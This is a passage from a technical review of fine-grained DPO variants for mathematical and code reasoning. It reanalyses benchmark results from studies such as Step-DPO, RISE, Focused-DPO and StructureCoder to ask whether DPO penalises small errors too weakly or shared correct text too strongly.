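On average, cDPO beats DPO by 6.7 points on GSM8K and 4.0 on MATH500. But adding a likelihood term to DPO, without locating the error, gains 4.9 and 2.9 points, nearly three quarters of the improvement. The extra gain from scoring tokens is clear for DeepSeekMath on GSM8K and small elsewhere. For DeepSeekMath on MATH500, it is 0.2 points, or one problem.

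Two details of the set-up make even this extra gain hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues doubled the learning rate for cDPO to make up for its smaller coefficients, which also doubled the push towards the chosen solutions. They also set DPO's $\beta$ to 1.0, ten times the common value. At that setting the pair weight falls below 0.05 once the margin reaches 3, and small shifts across a long solution can easily add up to that much. cDPO shrinks the contribution of routine tokens in the rejected response, so its margin should grow more slowly. A DPO baseline with a smaller $\beta$ would show how much of cDPO's lead comes from this slower growth.

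The study also tracked the log-probabilities of whole solutions for Llama-3 8B. DPO lowered them for both chosen and rejected solutions. Adding the likelihood term raised them for chosen solutions and lowered them less than DPO did for rejected ones. cDPO raised them for chosen solutions and sharply lowered them for rejected ones. A large fall in the log-probability of a solution several hundred tokens long could come from the critical token or from many others.

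### Starting from the first wrong step

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) works with steps instead of tokens. A model solves problems in numbered steps, and the researchers keep the solutions with a wrong final answer. GPT-4 or a person then finds the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected response. The model writes new continuations from the last correct step, and the first step of one that reaches the right answer becomes the chosen response. The correct steps before the error become part of the prompt.

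Step-DPO changes how the pairs are built. In ordinary DPO, two separately written solutions often diverge in the first line, so the correct steps before the error have no exact counterpart in the chosen response and receive a penalty. Step-DPO gives both responses the same opening and cuts them off one step later, which also removes the text after the error. Moving the shared steps into the prompt doesn't change the loss by itself, since their terms would cancel anyway.

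Lai and colleagues say ordinary DPO does poorly on mathematical reasoning both because it can't pinpoint the error and because rejecting a whole solution also rejects its correct steps. A better score for Step-DPO is compatible with either explanation.

With 5,000 pairs for each method, accuracy on the full MATH test set was as follows.

| Model | Supervised training only | With DPO | With Step-DPO |
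|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

The test set has 5,000 problems, so an accuracy near 55% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The smaller model's 0.8-point lead over DPO could be due to chance, but the larger model's 1.6-point lead is more convincing. With the full set of 10,000 pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model reached 64.7%.

Lai and colleagues also measured how often each model preferred the better response in held-out pairs, and by what margin. DPO did worse on both, and its margin stopped growing early. They conclude that DPO can't identify detailed errors. However, the held-out pairs appear to be single steps, the format that only the Step-DPO model had been trained on. The margin also doesn't show whether the wrong step became less likely or the right one more likely.

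The method depends on finding the first error correctly. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) criticises its reliance on people or GPT-4 to do this, and its neglect of the other steps. Full-Step-DPO trains a model to score every step and uses all the scores, rather than concentrating on the first error.

*GPO* (2025) focuses on critical steps. Its version of DPO beat ordinary DPO on all seven reported scores, by 1 to 7 points. The two largest gains were both from 20.0% to 26.7%, which would each be two more correct answers on a test of 30 problems.

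The paper also proves that the optimal solution to step-wise DPO gives each step its probability under the reference model times $e^{A/\beta}$, up to a normalising factor. Here $A$ is the step's advantage, meaning how much it raises or lowers the expected result compared with the average step at that point. The result holds when the reference model writes both continuations in a pair from the same point and the preference between them depends on their advantages.

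Suppose that 408 always leads to a right answer and 418 never does, so their advantages differ by 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of 408 over 418 by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. This would be more than enough to correct a model that started out 99% sure of 418. In this setting at least, the ideal solution penalises a small error severely, so any weakness must come from how far a real training run falls short of it.

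### Planting small errors in correct solutions

Another approach is to introduce errors into a correct solution. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, argue that most mistakes occur within otherwise sensible steps. In their analysis of Qwen2 7B, about 75% of errors fell into a few minor types, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a missing term. Calculation errors alone made up about 60%. GPT-4o classified the errors, and its labels matched a manual check in 46 of 50 cases.

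The RISE method has the model insert small errors into its own correct solutions, one step at a time. Each edit changes about ten tokens. The researchers discard edits that change too much and train on the rest as step-wise pairs, alongside ordinary pairs of whole solutions. They also add a likelihood term that applies only when a chosen response becomes less likely than it is under the reference model.

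The table gives accuracy with different parts of the method removed.

| Training pairs | Qwen2 7B: GSM8K | MATH | Llama 3.1 8B: GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
| Whole solutions only | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
| Edited steps only | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| Both | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |
| Both, without the likelihood term | 88.2 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 50.7 |

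Qwen2 gains 7.7 points on MATH, 6.0 of them from whole solutions alone. DPO on whole answers therefore worked well here, unlike in the results of Lai and colleagues. Adding the edited steps raised scores by a further 0.1 to 1.7 points across the four columns. Edited steps alone did about as well as whole solutions, so a model can learn a good deal from pairs that differ in only a few tokens.

Xu and colleagues added the likelihood term because they expected near-identical pairs to cause likelihood displacement, making correct solutions less likely. As the last row shows, removing the term lowered scores by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. Either little displacement occurred without it, or the displacement did little harm. The study doesn't report the probabilities needed to tell which.

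The RISE paper reports how often each kind of error occurs after training, which is more informative than total accuracy. Qwen2 made fewer small errors on MATH problems after training with RISE than after ordinary DPO. Wrong substitutions and missing terms became less common under RISE but not under DPO. This is the best evidence from these experiments that ordinary DPO fails to correct some small errors. The result may also have arisen because whole-solution pairs contain few errors of these kinds, giving DPO little opportunity to penalise them.

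The results do not clearly fit the idea that RISE works by penalising specific errors harder, which would lead one to expect more edited pairs to help and the choice of error to matter. Qwen2's accuracy fell as the number of edited pairs per problem rose above one, while Llama's peaked at three. Training on sets dominated by calculation errors, the most common kind in Qwen2's answers, gave 59.0% on MATH, compared with 58.6% for substitutions, 58.7% for omissions and 59.9% for a random mixture. Variety seems to have mattered more than matching the model's most frequent mistake.

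Xu and colleagues also claim that RISE beats Step-DPO by 4.1 points on MATH for Qwen2 7B, but the Step-DPO model started from a different version of Qwen2. Lai and colleagues had trained that version themselves, and it scored 54.8% before Step-DPO training. When both groups started from Qwen2-72B-Instruct, Step-DPO scored 70.8% and RISE 69.8%.

*PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2025) damages solutions more crudely. It replaces every digit in a step of GSM8K's worked solutions with a random one and leaves the words unchanged. After supervised training on the correct steps, it applies plain DPO with no likelihood term. Falcon2 11B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 54.7% to 55.4% after supervised training and to 58.9% after DPO. Mistral 7B's rose from 38.5% to 39.1% and then to 42.7%.

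Plain DPO on pairs with the same wording improved both models by about 3.5 points over supervised training, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such pairs inevitably damage a model. Lahlou and colleagues tested only final accuracy, so the chosen steps may still have become less probable.

It is less clear that the models learned arithmetic from this. In the rejected response, "17 × 24 = 408" might become "52 × 90 = 183". The two responses diverge at the first changed digit, which in nine cases out of ten is the first digit of the step. That digit usually belongs to a number copied from the question or an earlier line, so the full push teaches the model to copy 17 correctly. The chosen response still makes 408 more likely after "17 × 24 =", but the rejected response has no wrong result following the same text. Targeting the multiplication would require changing only the result.

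Another comparison in the same study comes closer to testing the effect of extra differences between chosen and rejected steps. The chosen steps stayed the same, but a weaker model wrote the rejected steps before the researchers randomised the digits, so the pairs differed in wording as well as numbers. With Llama 7B as the weaker model, Falcon2 reached only 56.1%, and with Gemma 2B it scored 53.7%, lower than after supervised training. Saturation could explain this if differences in style produced most of the margin, leaving too weak a penalty on the digits. The weaker model may also have written sensible steps in which the random digits were the only fault, so that DPO penalised everything else in the step too strongly, including good wording.

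### Too weak on the error or too strong on the rest?

Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, argue that the penalty on wrong solutions can be too strong. Correct and wrong solutions share symbols, intermediate results and whole lines of working, so lowering a wrong solution's probability can also suppress text that correct solutions need. The problem could get worse in mathematics, where the labels are certain, because the DPO margin has no upper limit. Training can keep lowering the wrong solution's probability long after the model has stopped preferring it.

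Oh and colleagues compared the updates from preferred and rejected answers on MATH, a dialogue dataset and film reviews. The two updates opposed each other much more on MATH than on the other two datasets. The rejected solutions also had consistently larger gradients than the correct ones.

Updates in opposite directions can cancel, as they do in the opening of a minimal pair, so the larger gradients matter more. Oh and colleagues say these gradients are larger because the gradient grows in inverse proportion to a solution's probability, but this overstates the imbalance, as Yan and colleagues' argument does. A simpler explanation may be that wrong solutions contain more tokens that the model was unsure about.

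Their remedy modifies a simpler method than DPO, which they call Off-RL. It has no pairs. Each solution is either correct or wrong, and its coefficient is proportional to the geometric mean of its token probabilities, with a minus sign if it is wrong. A wrong solution thus receives a smaller penalty as it becomes less likely. According to Oh and colleagues, this reduction comes too late, after the shared text has already suffered. Future Policy Approximation (FPA) bases the coefficient on a forecast of where training is heading. It extends each logit's movement away from the reference model by a factor $\lambda$:

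$$\hat z = z_\theta + \lambda\,(z_\theta - z_{\text{ref}}).$$

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens and training has lowered the probability of the one in a wrong solution from 0.9 to 0.8. With $\lambda = 2$, the forecast probability is 0.44. If every token in the solution behaved like this, the solution's penalty would be about half of what Off-RL applies. The forecasts are fairly accurate. At 5,000 training steps, the KL divergence from the model's actual state at 20,000 steps was 12.69, and extending the movement with $\lambda = 2$ reduced it to 0.67.

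The latest version of the study, which includes problems from a 2026 mathematics contest, is also the most recent comparison of the older remedies. The table shows the models' average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after training on their own solutions to MATH problems.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
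| DPO with a likelihood term | 45.3 | 45.7 | 29.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 44.9 | 47.2 | 25.0 |
| Off-RL | 46.3 | 47.4 | 29.7 |
| FPA | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

FPA has the best average for all three models. It reduces the penalty on the entire wrong solution, including the wrong token. If DPO-like methods failed mainly because they penalised that token too weakly, a method that penalises it even less should not do better. When Oh and colleagues applied the forecast only to wrong solutions, Qwen3 still improved from 46.3% to 47.9%, so part of the gain comes from the smaller penalty.

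However, simply halving the penalty on wrong solutions lowered Qwen3's average to 45.1%, so a weaker penalty isn't always better, and its timing evidently matters. The likelihood term, which gave most of the gain in Lin and colleagues' experiments, made Qwen3 worse on average than plain DPO did. It raised the model's score on GSM8K (88.6% against 85.1%) but lowered its score on MATH500 (64.7% against 69.4%). The results from 2024 may therefore not carry over to newer models or harder problems.

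The probability measurements in this study are for Off-RL, not DPO. Under Off-RL, correct and wrong solutions both became less likely, and accuracy collapsed after about 14,000 steps of prolonged training. Under FPA, the probability of correct solutions stayed fairly stable. Off-RL gives the correct and wrong solutions different coefficients, so the terms for an identical opening don't cancel, and the damage to shared text could be worse than in DPO.

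The experiments suggest more strongly that DPO penalises correct text too much than that it penalises the error too little. cDPO removes penalty from shared text, and the likelihood term offsets that penalty. FPA reduces the whole penalty. None of the three methods raises the coefficient on the wrong token relative to the chosen response. The error counts of Xu and colleagues suggest the opposite, but the training data may explain them.

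A direct test would take little compute. One could fix the text up to "17 × 24 =" in a set of held-out solutions and record the probabilities of 408, 418 and the correct words that follow during DPO. If the penalty on the error is too weak, 418 will stay likely and the probabilities of the correct words will hold steady, whereas if the penalty on correct text is too strong, 418 and the correct words will all become less likely.

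Softening the penalty on wrong answers still helped a current model when training targeted only the first wrong step. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on the 10,000 step-wise pairs that Lai and colleagues had published. DPO raised its average from 38.8% to 44.2%, while Off-RL and FPA, which soften the penalty, reached 44.8% and 47.3%. DPO on the model's own whole solutions reached 47.9%. The step-wise pairs came from other models, which probably explains part of the gap between the two DPO results.

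## What have experiments on code shown?

Small errors are easier to study in code than in mathematics. Unit tests check whether a program is correct by running it on chosen inputs and comparing its output with the right answer. A failing program often differs from a passing one in a single expression, and comparing the text of the two can then locate the error without resampling or human annotators. Three studies from 2025 use such comparisons to concentrate DPO on the error. One of them also compares the probabilities of the right and wrong code at that point, which the experiments on mathematics didn't do.

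### Two programs that differ in one line

Ren and colleagues show two 17-line programs. Most of each program is a function that checks whether a number is prime. A second function, `check_prime_area(x, y)`, computes an area and returns "YES" if the area isn't prime and "NO" if it is. The programs differ only in line 16, which is `area = x * x - y * y` in the correct program and `area = x * y - (x - y) * (x - y)` in the wrong one.

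The programs diverge after `area = x *`, where one continues with `x` and the other with `y`. The shared code before that point cancels in the DPO margin, and the training update applies in full to the choice between `x` and `y`. Ren and colleagues use the pair to argue that DPO also penalises correct code that follows an error. Here only one line follows, and a model that has seen the rest of the program probably predicts it almost perfectly, so the damage should be small. An error in the second line would expose far more correct code to the penalty.

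The label on such a pair is only as reliable as the tests. With $x = 5$ and $y = 4$, the correct area is 9 and the wrong program computes 19, so the correct program returns "YES" and the wrong one returns "NO". With $x = 6$ and $y = 5$, the areas are 11 and 29. Both are prime, so both programs return "NO", and a test with only this input would pass the wrong program.

Wrong programs also pass tests in practice. HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python problems, has about ten tests per problem, and an extended version, HumanEval+, has about 750. Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct 7B, a model trained for programming, solves 91.5% of the problems when judged by the original tests and 84.1% when judged by the extended ones, so 12 of its programs pass the original tests but are wrong.

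Security flaws are even harder to label this way, because an insecure program can give the right output on every ordinary input. *Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests finding such flaws with static analysis, which examines a program without running it, but leaves this to future work.

HumanEval is also small. One problem is worth 0.6 points, so a gain of 2.5 points means solving about four more problems. MBPP, a set of 378 basic Python exercises, also has an extended version. Many of the differences below come from only a few problems.

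### Penalising only the lines that changed

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IterPref*, built their preference pairs by debugging. GPT-4o wrote programming tasks, programs and tests. About 37% of the programs passed first time. A language model tried to repair the others using the error messages, and after up to five rounds about 67% passed. For each program that needed repair and eventually passed, the researchers used the final version as the chosen response and a random earlier version as the rejected one. In one example, the failing program computes a sample variance by dividing by the number of values instead of by that number minus one.

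The researchers removed pairs that differed only in comments, layout or variable names, and pairs with more than 20 changed lines in the failing program. This left 59,302 pairs. To locate the error in each, they found the longest sequence of lines that both versions contain in the same order. Any line of the failing program outside this sequence counts as changed. Write $D^-$ for the positions of the tokens in those lines. The method, which a later version of the paper calls Target-DPO, replaces the DPO margin with

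$$\Delta_{\text{mask}} = G(y^+) - \sum_{t \in D^-} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})}.$$

The chosen program still counts in full, but in the rejected program only the changed lines count.

With this mask, the tokens in the wrong line start with the same penalty coefficient as under DPO. The shared opening no longer cancels, however, so the model also receives something like supervised training on the shared code. One drawback is that gains on the shared code now add to the margin. If 300 shared tokens each gain 0.05 in log-probability, they add 15, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the pair weight falls from 0.50 to 0.18. The wrong line then receives about a third of its original penalty, so the mask can cause saturation sooner than DPO would.

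The table shows the share of problems that CodeQwen1.5 7B Chat solved on the first attempt. BigCodeBench, a harder set, tests whether a model can call library functions correctly.

| Training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench, complete | BigCodeBench, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 78.7 | 79.4 | 69.0 | 43.6 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 79.3 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 43.3 | 36.1 |
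| Supervised training on the correct programs | 87.8 | 83.5 | 82.3 | 69.6 | 45.6 | 35.9 |
| Masked DPO | 89.6 | 85.4 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 48.7 | 39.9 |
| Masked DPO, half the examples unmasked | 83.5 | 79.3 | 81.5 | 66.1 | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| Masked DPO, with one or two more lines on each side | 83.5 | 76.8 | 80.2 | 65.1 | 44.5 | 34.7 |

On HumanEval, the model solved seven fewer problems after DPO and ten more after training with the masked loss. Plain DPO appears to have used the same pairs, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. Another baseline, Code-Optimise, used its own data and is less informative. But supervised training on only the correct programs also let the model solve seven more problems, so ignoring the failing programs would account for 14 of the 17 problems that separate masked DPO from DPO.

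Masked DPO scores 2.1 points above supervised training on average across the six columns, while DPO scores 3.9 points below it. Using the failing programs therefore helped when the loss penalised only the changed lines and hurt when it penalised whole programs.

The last row of the table supports the same reading. Extending the mask by a line or two doesn't change the coefficient on the wrong line but penalises its correct neighbours, and the average falls from 69.6 to 64.1. Oddly, though, this lowers the average more than leaving half the examples unmasked, which penalises far more correct code. With a version of the method that includes a likelihood term, the extra lines lower Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's score by only 2.4 points. It would be a mistake to read much into the exact sizes of these effects.

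Another experiment shows how much good code the failing programs contain. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a base model, supervised training on either the correct programs or the failing ones. Its average over the two versions of HumanEval rose from 57.3% to 85.5% with the correct programs and to 82.7% with the failing ones. They present the gap as evidence that their tests separate good programs from bad, but the failing programs still gave about nine tenths of the benefit. Part of this must come from learning the expected format of an answer. Even so, a loss that lowers the probability of a whole failing program also penalises a lot of what the model needs to write correct ones.

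Adding a likelihood term helped Pang and colleagues in mathematics, but it made ordinary DPO worse in Wu and colleagues' experiments on code. The average over nine scores fell from 47.0 to 46.0 for CodeQwen and from 45.5 to 43.6 for DeepSeek-Coder 7B. Without the term, DPO lowered DeepSeek-Coder's HumanEval score by 6 points, raised its MBPP score by 2 and left its average unchanged, while masked DPO raised the average to 48.8.

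Whether masked DPO beat supervised training also depended on $\beta$. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, masked DPO averaged 69.7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 67.5 at $\beta = 0.5$, while supervised training averaged 68.7. Earlier saturation at the larger $\beta$ could explain the lower score, but a larger $\beta$ also holds the model closer to its reference, and we can't separate the two effects using these scores.

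Wu and colleagues also counted common crashes, such as those caused by requesting a dictionary key that doesn't exist. On BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B produced 369 such crashes after DPO with a likelihood term and 308 after the masked version of the same loss. This count is more relevant to the question than a pass rate, but it doesn't include errors that don't cause a crash, like the wrong expression in `check_prime_area`.

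### Raising the weight on the error

Unlike the mask, Focused-DPO gives the wrong code a larger coefficient, so it comes closest to testing whether DPO penalises small errors too weakly.

The model being trained writes ten programs and ten sets of tests for each problem. Neither is reliable, so Zhang and colleagues use each to score the other, with a method based on PageRank, the algorithm that rates web pages by their links. A program scores well if it passes highly rated tests, and a test scores well if highly rated programs pass it. The tests that the top program passes then serve as the standard for the other programs.

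To locate the error, the researchers compare each correct program with each incorrect one and remove the opening and ending that the two share. They call the remaining middle the error-prone point. For each problem, they choose a pair with a large difference in rank and long shared parts. With Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct 7B, the middle averages 57 tokens in the correct program and 43 in the incorrect one, about a third of the code. Programs often contain an error larger than one wrong expression, or several errors with good code between them.

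Write $m^+$ and $m^-$ for the two middles and $s^+$ for the ending of the correct program, and let $G$ of a part be its gain in log-probability given the text before it. The margin becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{focus}} = w\,\big[G(m^+) - G(m^-)\big] + G(s^+),$$

with $w = 2$ in the main experiments. The shared opening cancels. The ending of the incorrect program doesn't appear at all, because Zhang and colleagues found that endings had little to do with whether a program was correct.

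The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct 7B with different weights.

| Training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 84.1 | 82.8 | 71.4 |
| DPO | 92.1 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 74.3 |
| Focused-DPO, $w = 1$ | 92.7 | 87.2 | 83.9 | 74.9 |
| Focused-DPO, $w = 2$ | 92.7 | 87.8 | 84.7 | 76.2 |
| Focused-DPO, $w = 3$ | 92.7 | 87.2 | 84.4 | 75.7 |
| Focused-DPO, $w = 5$ | 89.6 | 76.8 | 82.0 | 68.8 |
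| Focused-DPO, $w = 2$, with the incorrect program's ending | 92.7 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.9 |

Doubling the weight on the middle ($w = 2$) let the model solve one more problem on HumanEval+, three more on MBPP and five more on MBPP+, but no more on HumanEval. Removing the penalty on the incorrect program's ending helped about as much. At $w = 5$, the model solved 18 fewer problems on HumanEval+ than at $w = 2$ and did worse than before training. If DPO's main problem were a small coefficient on the error, one would expect doubling it to help more.

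The factor $w$ multiplies the reward for the correct middle as well as the penalty. It also multiplies what both contribute to the margin, so the pair weight falls sooner and part of the extra push at the start is lost later in training.

Focused-DPO did better than DPO on all five models in the study, by an average of 2.3 points over the four test sets. The largest gain was on Magicoder 6.7B, which went from 73.2% on HumanEval to 76.2% with DPO and 82.3% with Focused-DPO. Zhang and colleagues highlight a relative improvement of 43% on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. That improvement was for Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, which originally solved about nine of the 270 problems, compared with about five after DPO and about thirteen after Focused-DPO.

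Elsewhere in the same study, ordinary DPO raised 18 of the 20 scores on HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions, and lowered none. In a separate run, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B scored 73.2% on HumanEval after supervised training and 83.5% after DPO on a dataset of 93,000 examples. Focused-DPO then raised the score to 87.2%. Ordinary DPO, whose loss treats each program as a whole, therefore accounted for 10.3 of the 14 percentage points gained.

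### Is the model undecided at the error?

Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct 7B almost never recovers from an error in the middle section, where the two programs differ. They gave the model the shared opening and one of the two middles, and had it finish the program. After the correct middle, 90% of the completions passed. After the incorrect one, 3% passed, and the success rate was only 12% even with ten attempts.

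They then subtracted the probability of the incorrect middle from that of the correct one. Before Focused-DPO training, the differences clustered around zero, even though developers had already trained the model on millions of examples, partly with DPO. After Focused-DPO, the model strongly preferred the correct middles on problems held out from training.

The change after training is good evidence that the method works where it is meant to. The lack of preference before training is weaker evidence against DPO, because the pairs come from the model's own samples and the researchers removed problems that the model nearly always solved or nearly always failed. This selects for pairs where the model has no strong preference.

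Measuring the difference between two probabilities may also hide a preference that their ratio would show. If the probabilities are for whole middles, they are tiny. For example, if every token has a probability of 0.9, a middle of 57 tokens has a probability of 0.002 and one of 43 tokens has 0.011. The difference is close to zero, even though the shorter middle is more than four times as likely.

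Zhang and colleagues report this measurement only before training and after Focused-DPO. The same measurement after ordinary DPO on the same pairs would help most. Ordinary DPO may have shifted the preference nearly as far but made the model worse in other ways, or it may have left the preference almost unchanged. These outcomes would need different remedies.

### Training on one block at a time

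Ren and colleagues avoid having to locate the error by controlling where it can occur. Their method, StructureCoder, starts from a correct program in APPS, a collection of contest problems with tests. It parses the program into a syntax tree and removes one block, such as a loop, a conditional or a function. The model then fills the gap, given the code on both sides. Many code models can do this because developers train them to complete code in the middle of a file.

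The model writes five versions of a block of code from a program. Ren and colleagues put each version back into the program, run the tests and pair a version that passes with a similar one that fails. In half the training examples, the prompt contains the code before and after the block, and the model fills the gap. In the other half, the program appears in its normal order as the answer to a chat request. In both formats, only the block counts in the loss. Training moves from short blocks to long ones.

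Ordinary DPO, trained on whole programs that the same model wrote for the same 5,000 problems, was the main comparison.

| Model and training | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 70.7 | 69.2 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 25.2 |
| with DPO | 74.4 | 73.5 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 28.6 |
| with StructureCoder | 75.6 | 75.7 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 84.1 | 73.6 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 35.8 |
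| with DPO | 84.8 | 75.4 | 12.7 | 10.8 | 37.4 |
| with StructureCoder | 86.0 | 75.7 | 13.9 | 13.4 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 88.4 | 83.5 | 16.2 | 16.8 | 41.0 |
| with DPO | 88.4 | 83.1 | 19.8 | 17.5 | 41.8 |
| with StructureCoder | 90.9 | 85.7 | 20.1 | 18.3 | 41.8 |

Averaged over all eight scores, which include the extended test sets and a hard subset of BigCodeBench, DPO gained 3.0 points for the smallest model, 0.8 for the middle one and 0.7 for the largest. StructureCoder scored about 1.5 points higher than DPO at each size. On APPS, the source of the training problems, the 7B model gained 3.6 points with DPO and 3.9 with StructureCoder. StructureCoder's advantage for this model is mainly on other test sets, so it may teach more general habits.

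Ren and colleagues tested their argument about the code after the error by putting that code back into the loss. With the 1.5B model, this lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 10.8 to 8.2, while the average of the other seven scores hardly changed. The full effect might be larger, because the change could only affect the chat-style examples. In the fill-in format, the code after the gap comes before the block and would cancel. But almost any change to the method lowered the LiveCodeBench score. Shuffling the order of the blocks lowered it to 9.0, and training only on chat-style examples lowered it to 8.6.

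Another run also included the code before the block in the loss. That code is identical in both programs and cancels exactly, so this run should differ from the previous one only by chance. Their scores differ by 1.2 points on HumanEval and by half a point or less elsewhere. This gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance, and on HumanEval that variation is as large as StructureCoder's lead over DPO for the two smaller models.

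The study also tested Focused-DPO independently. On HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions, Focused-DPO beat DPO by an average of 1.2 points with the 7B model, close to the 1.4 that Zhang and colleagues found. With the 1.5B model, it scored 1.2 points below DPO. Ren and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's programs share shorter openings and endings, which leaves the method less to focus on.

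### Why DPO hurt in one study and helped in the others

Wu and colleagues found that DPO lowered the HumanEval score by about 4 points for CodeQwen and 6 for DeepSeek-Coder. In experiments by Ren and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, DPO helped slightly in most cases.

The most likely reason is that GPT-4o wrote the drafts in the debugging data, while in the other two studies the model being trained wrote the programs. With GPT-4o's drafts, DPO's penalty probably fell heavily on harmless code that the trained model was unlikely to write, and masking would remove most of that penalty. The same difference would explain why supervised training did so well for Wu and colleagues, since it taught the model to imitate a stronger one. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on the models' own correct programs, HumanEval scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. DPO and supervised training did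 about equally well in that study, with DPO ahead on seven scores, behind on six and level on seven.

The learning rate may have contributed. Wu and colleagues list a rate ten times that of Ren and colleagues for models of this size, and a large rate makes any damage to shared code worse. But it was only twice the rate used by Zhang and colleagues, whose DPO runs were stable.

The effect of a masked loss also seems to depend on the set-up. When Wu and colleagues counted only the changed lines in both programs, the model lost much of its ability to write code. They conclude that a model has to learn from complete correct programs. But StructureCoder counts only the replaced block in both programs and it worked, so restricting the loss to the difference is evidently not harmful in itself. Some of StructureCoder's blocks are whole functions, though.

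*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) proposes that supervised training is best when a task has a verifiably optimal solution, and that adding DPO helps when it doesn't. Passing tests is closer to the first case, which would explain the strength of supervised training there. The gains from masked and focused losses are an exception, since they come from failing programs on tasks with clear tests. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) found that supervised training made some code models worse, and that models that stayed stable through it generally did well in later preference training.

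One result from Ren and colleagues bears on whether DPO's penalty is too weak or too broad. StructureCoder produces more training examples than DPO from the same problems, so they also ran DPO for extra epochs until it had trained on as many examples. Its score fell from 74.4% to 66.5% on HumanEval and from 9.3% to 2.0% on APPS, leaving both below the untrained model's. If the penalty on the wrong expressions had only been too weak, more passes over the same pairs should have helped. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, which is plausible with so few problems, but repeatedly penalising correct code would produce the same drop.

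## Can the loss be made to single out the critical tokens?

Masks and token weights are worth the trouble only if DPO can't find the error by itself. Some of the researchers who developed DPO argue that it can. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that a model trained on whole-answer labels still implies a separate reward for every token:

$$\hat r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

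Over a whole answer these rewards add up to $\beta G(y)$, the quantity in the DPO loss. If training reached its ideal solution, each of them would equal

$$\hat r_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward for the token and $V_t$ is the value of the text before it, roughly how good an outcome the model can still expect from there.

Suppose the only true reward comes at the end, for a right answer. When the model writes 418, failure becomes certain, so the value drops and the implicit reward of 418 is negative. The words "pencils in all" that follow don't change the outcome, so their implicit reward is zero. The ideal solution therefore puts the whole penalty on the wrong number, even though nobody labelled individual tokens.

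To see whether a real model comes close to this, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant named a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level position. They altered a correct summary of the post, changing the offer to 250,000 and the position to a management one. The implicit rewards singled out both errors, while the other tokens kept similar values. Rafailov and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative and call for a larger study.

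The example shows that DPO can end up dividing the blame sensibly, but not that equal coefficients are an efficient way to achieve this. The loss for a single pair depends only on the total, so training needs other pairs to separate the number from "pencils in all". Harmless words occur in both chosen and rejected responses, so the updates to them tend to cancel over a dataset, while updates to a recurring error add up. This may take many pairs, and we can't tell how many from the rewards of a finished model.

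The altered summary is also an easy case, because an offer of 250,000 is very unlikely after a request for 38,000 to 45,000, and DPO pushes hardest on unlikely tokens. A harder test would be a wrong number that the model gives a probability of 0.99.

Unlikely tokens may stand out for reasons unrelated to correctness. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) measured how much each token's implicit reward fluctuated during the second half of a DPO run. The fluctuation closely followed the reference model's entropy at that position, which measures how spread out its next-token probabilities are (rank correlation 0.86). They also cite work by Chen and others in which implicit rewards put too much weight on punctuation and line breaks. Inserting an unexpected but correct figure into the summary would show whether the rewards single out errors or any unexpected token.

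### What a weight can and cannot do

Methods that want to help DPO along multiply each token's log-ratio by a weight. The margin becomes

$$\Delta_w = \sum_t w^+_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t})} - \sum_t w^-_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})},$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_w)$ as before. A rejected token now has the coefficient $-w^-_t\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta_w)$. DPO sets every weight to one, while cDPO and the mask of Wu and colleagues set some rejected weights below one.

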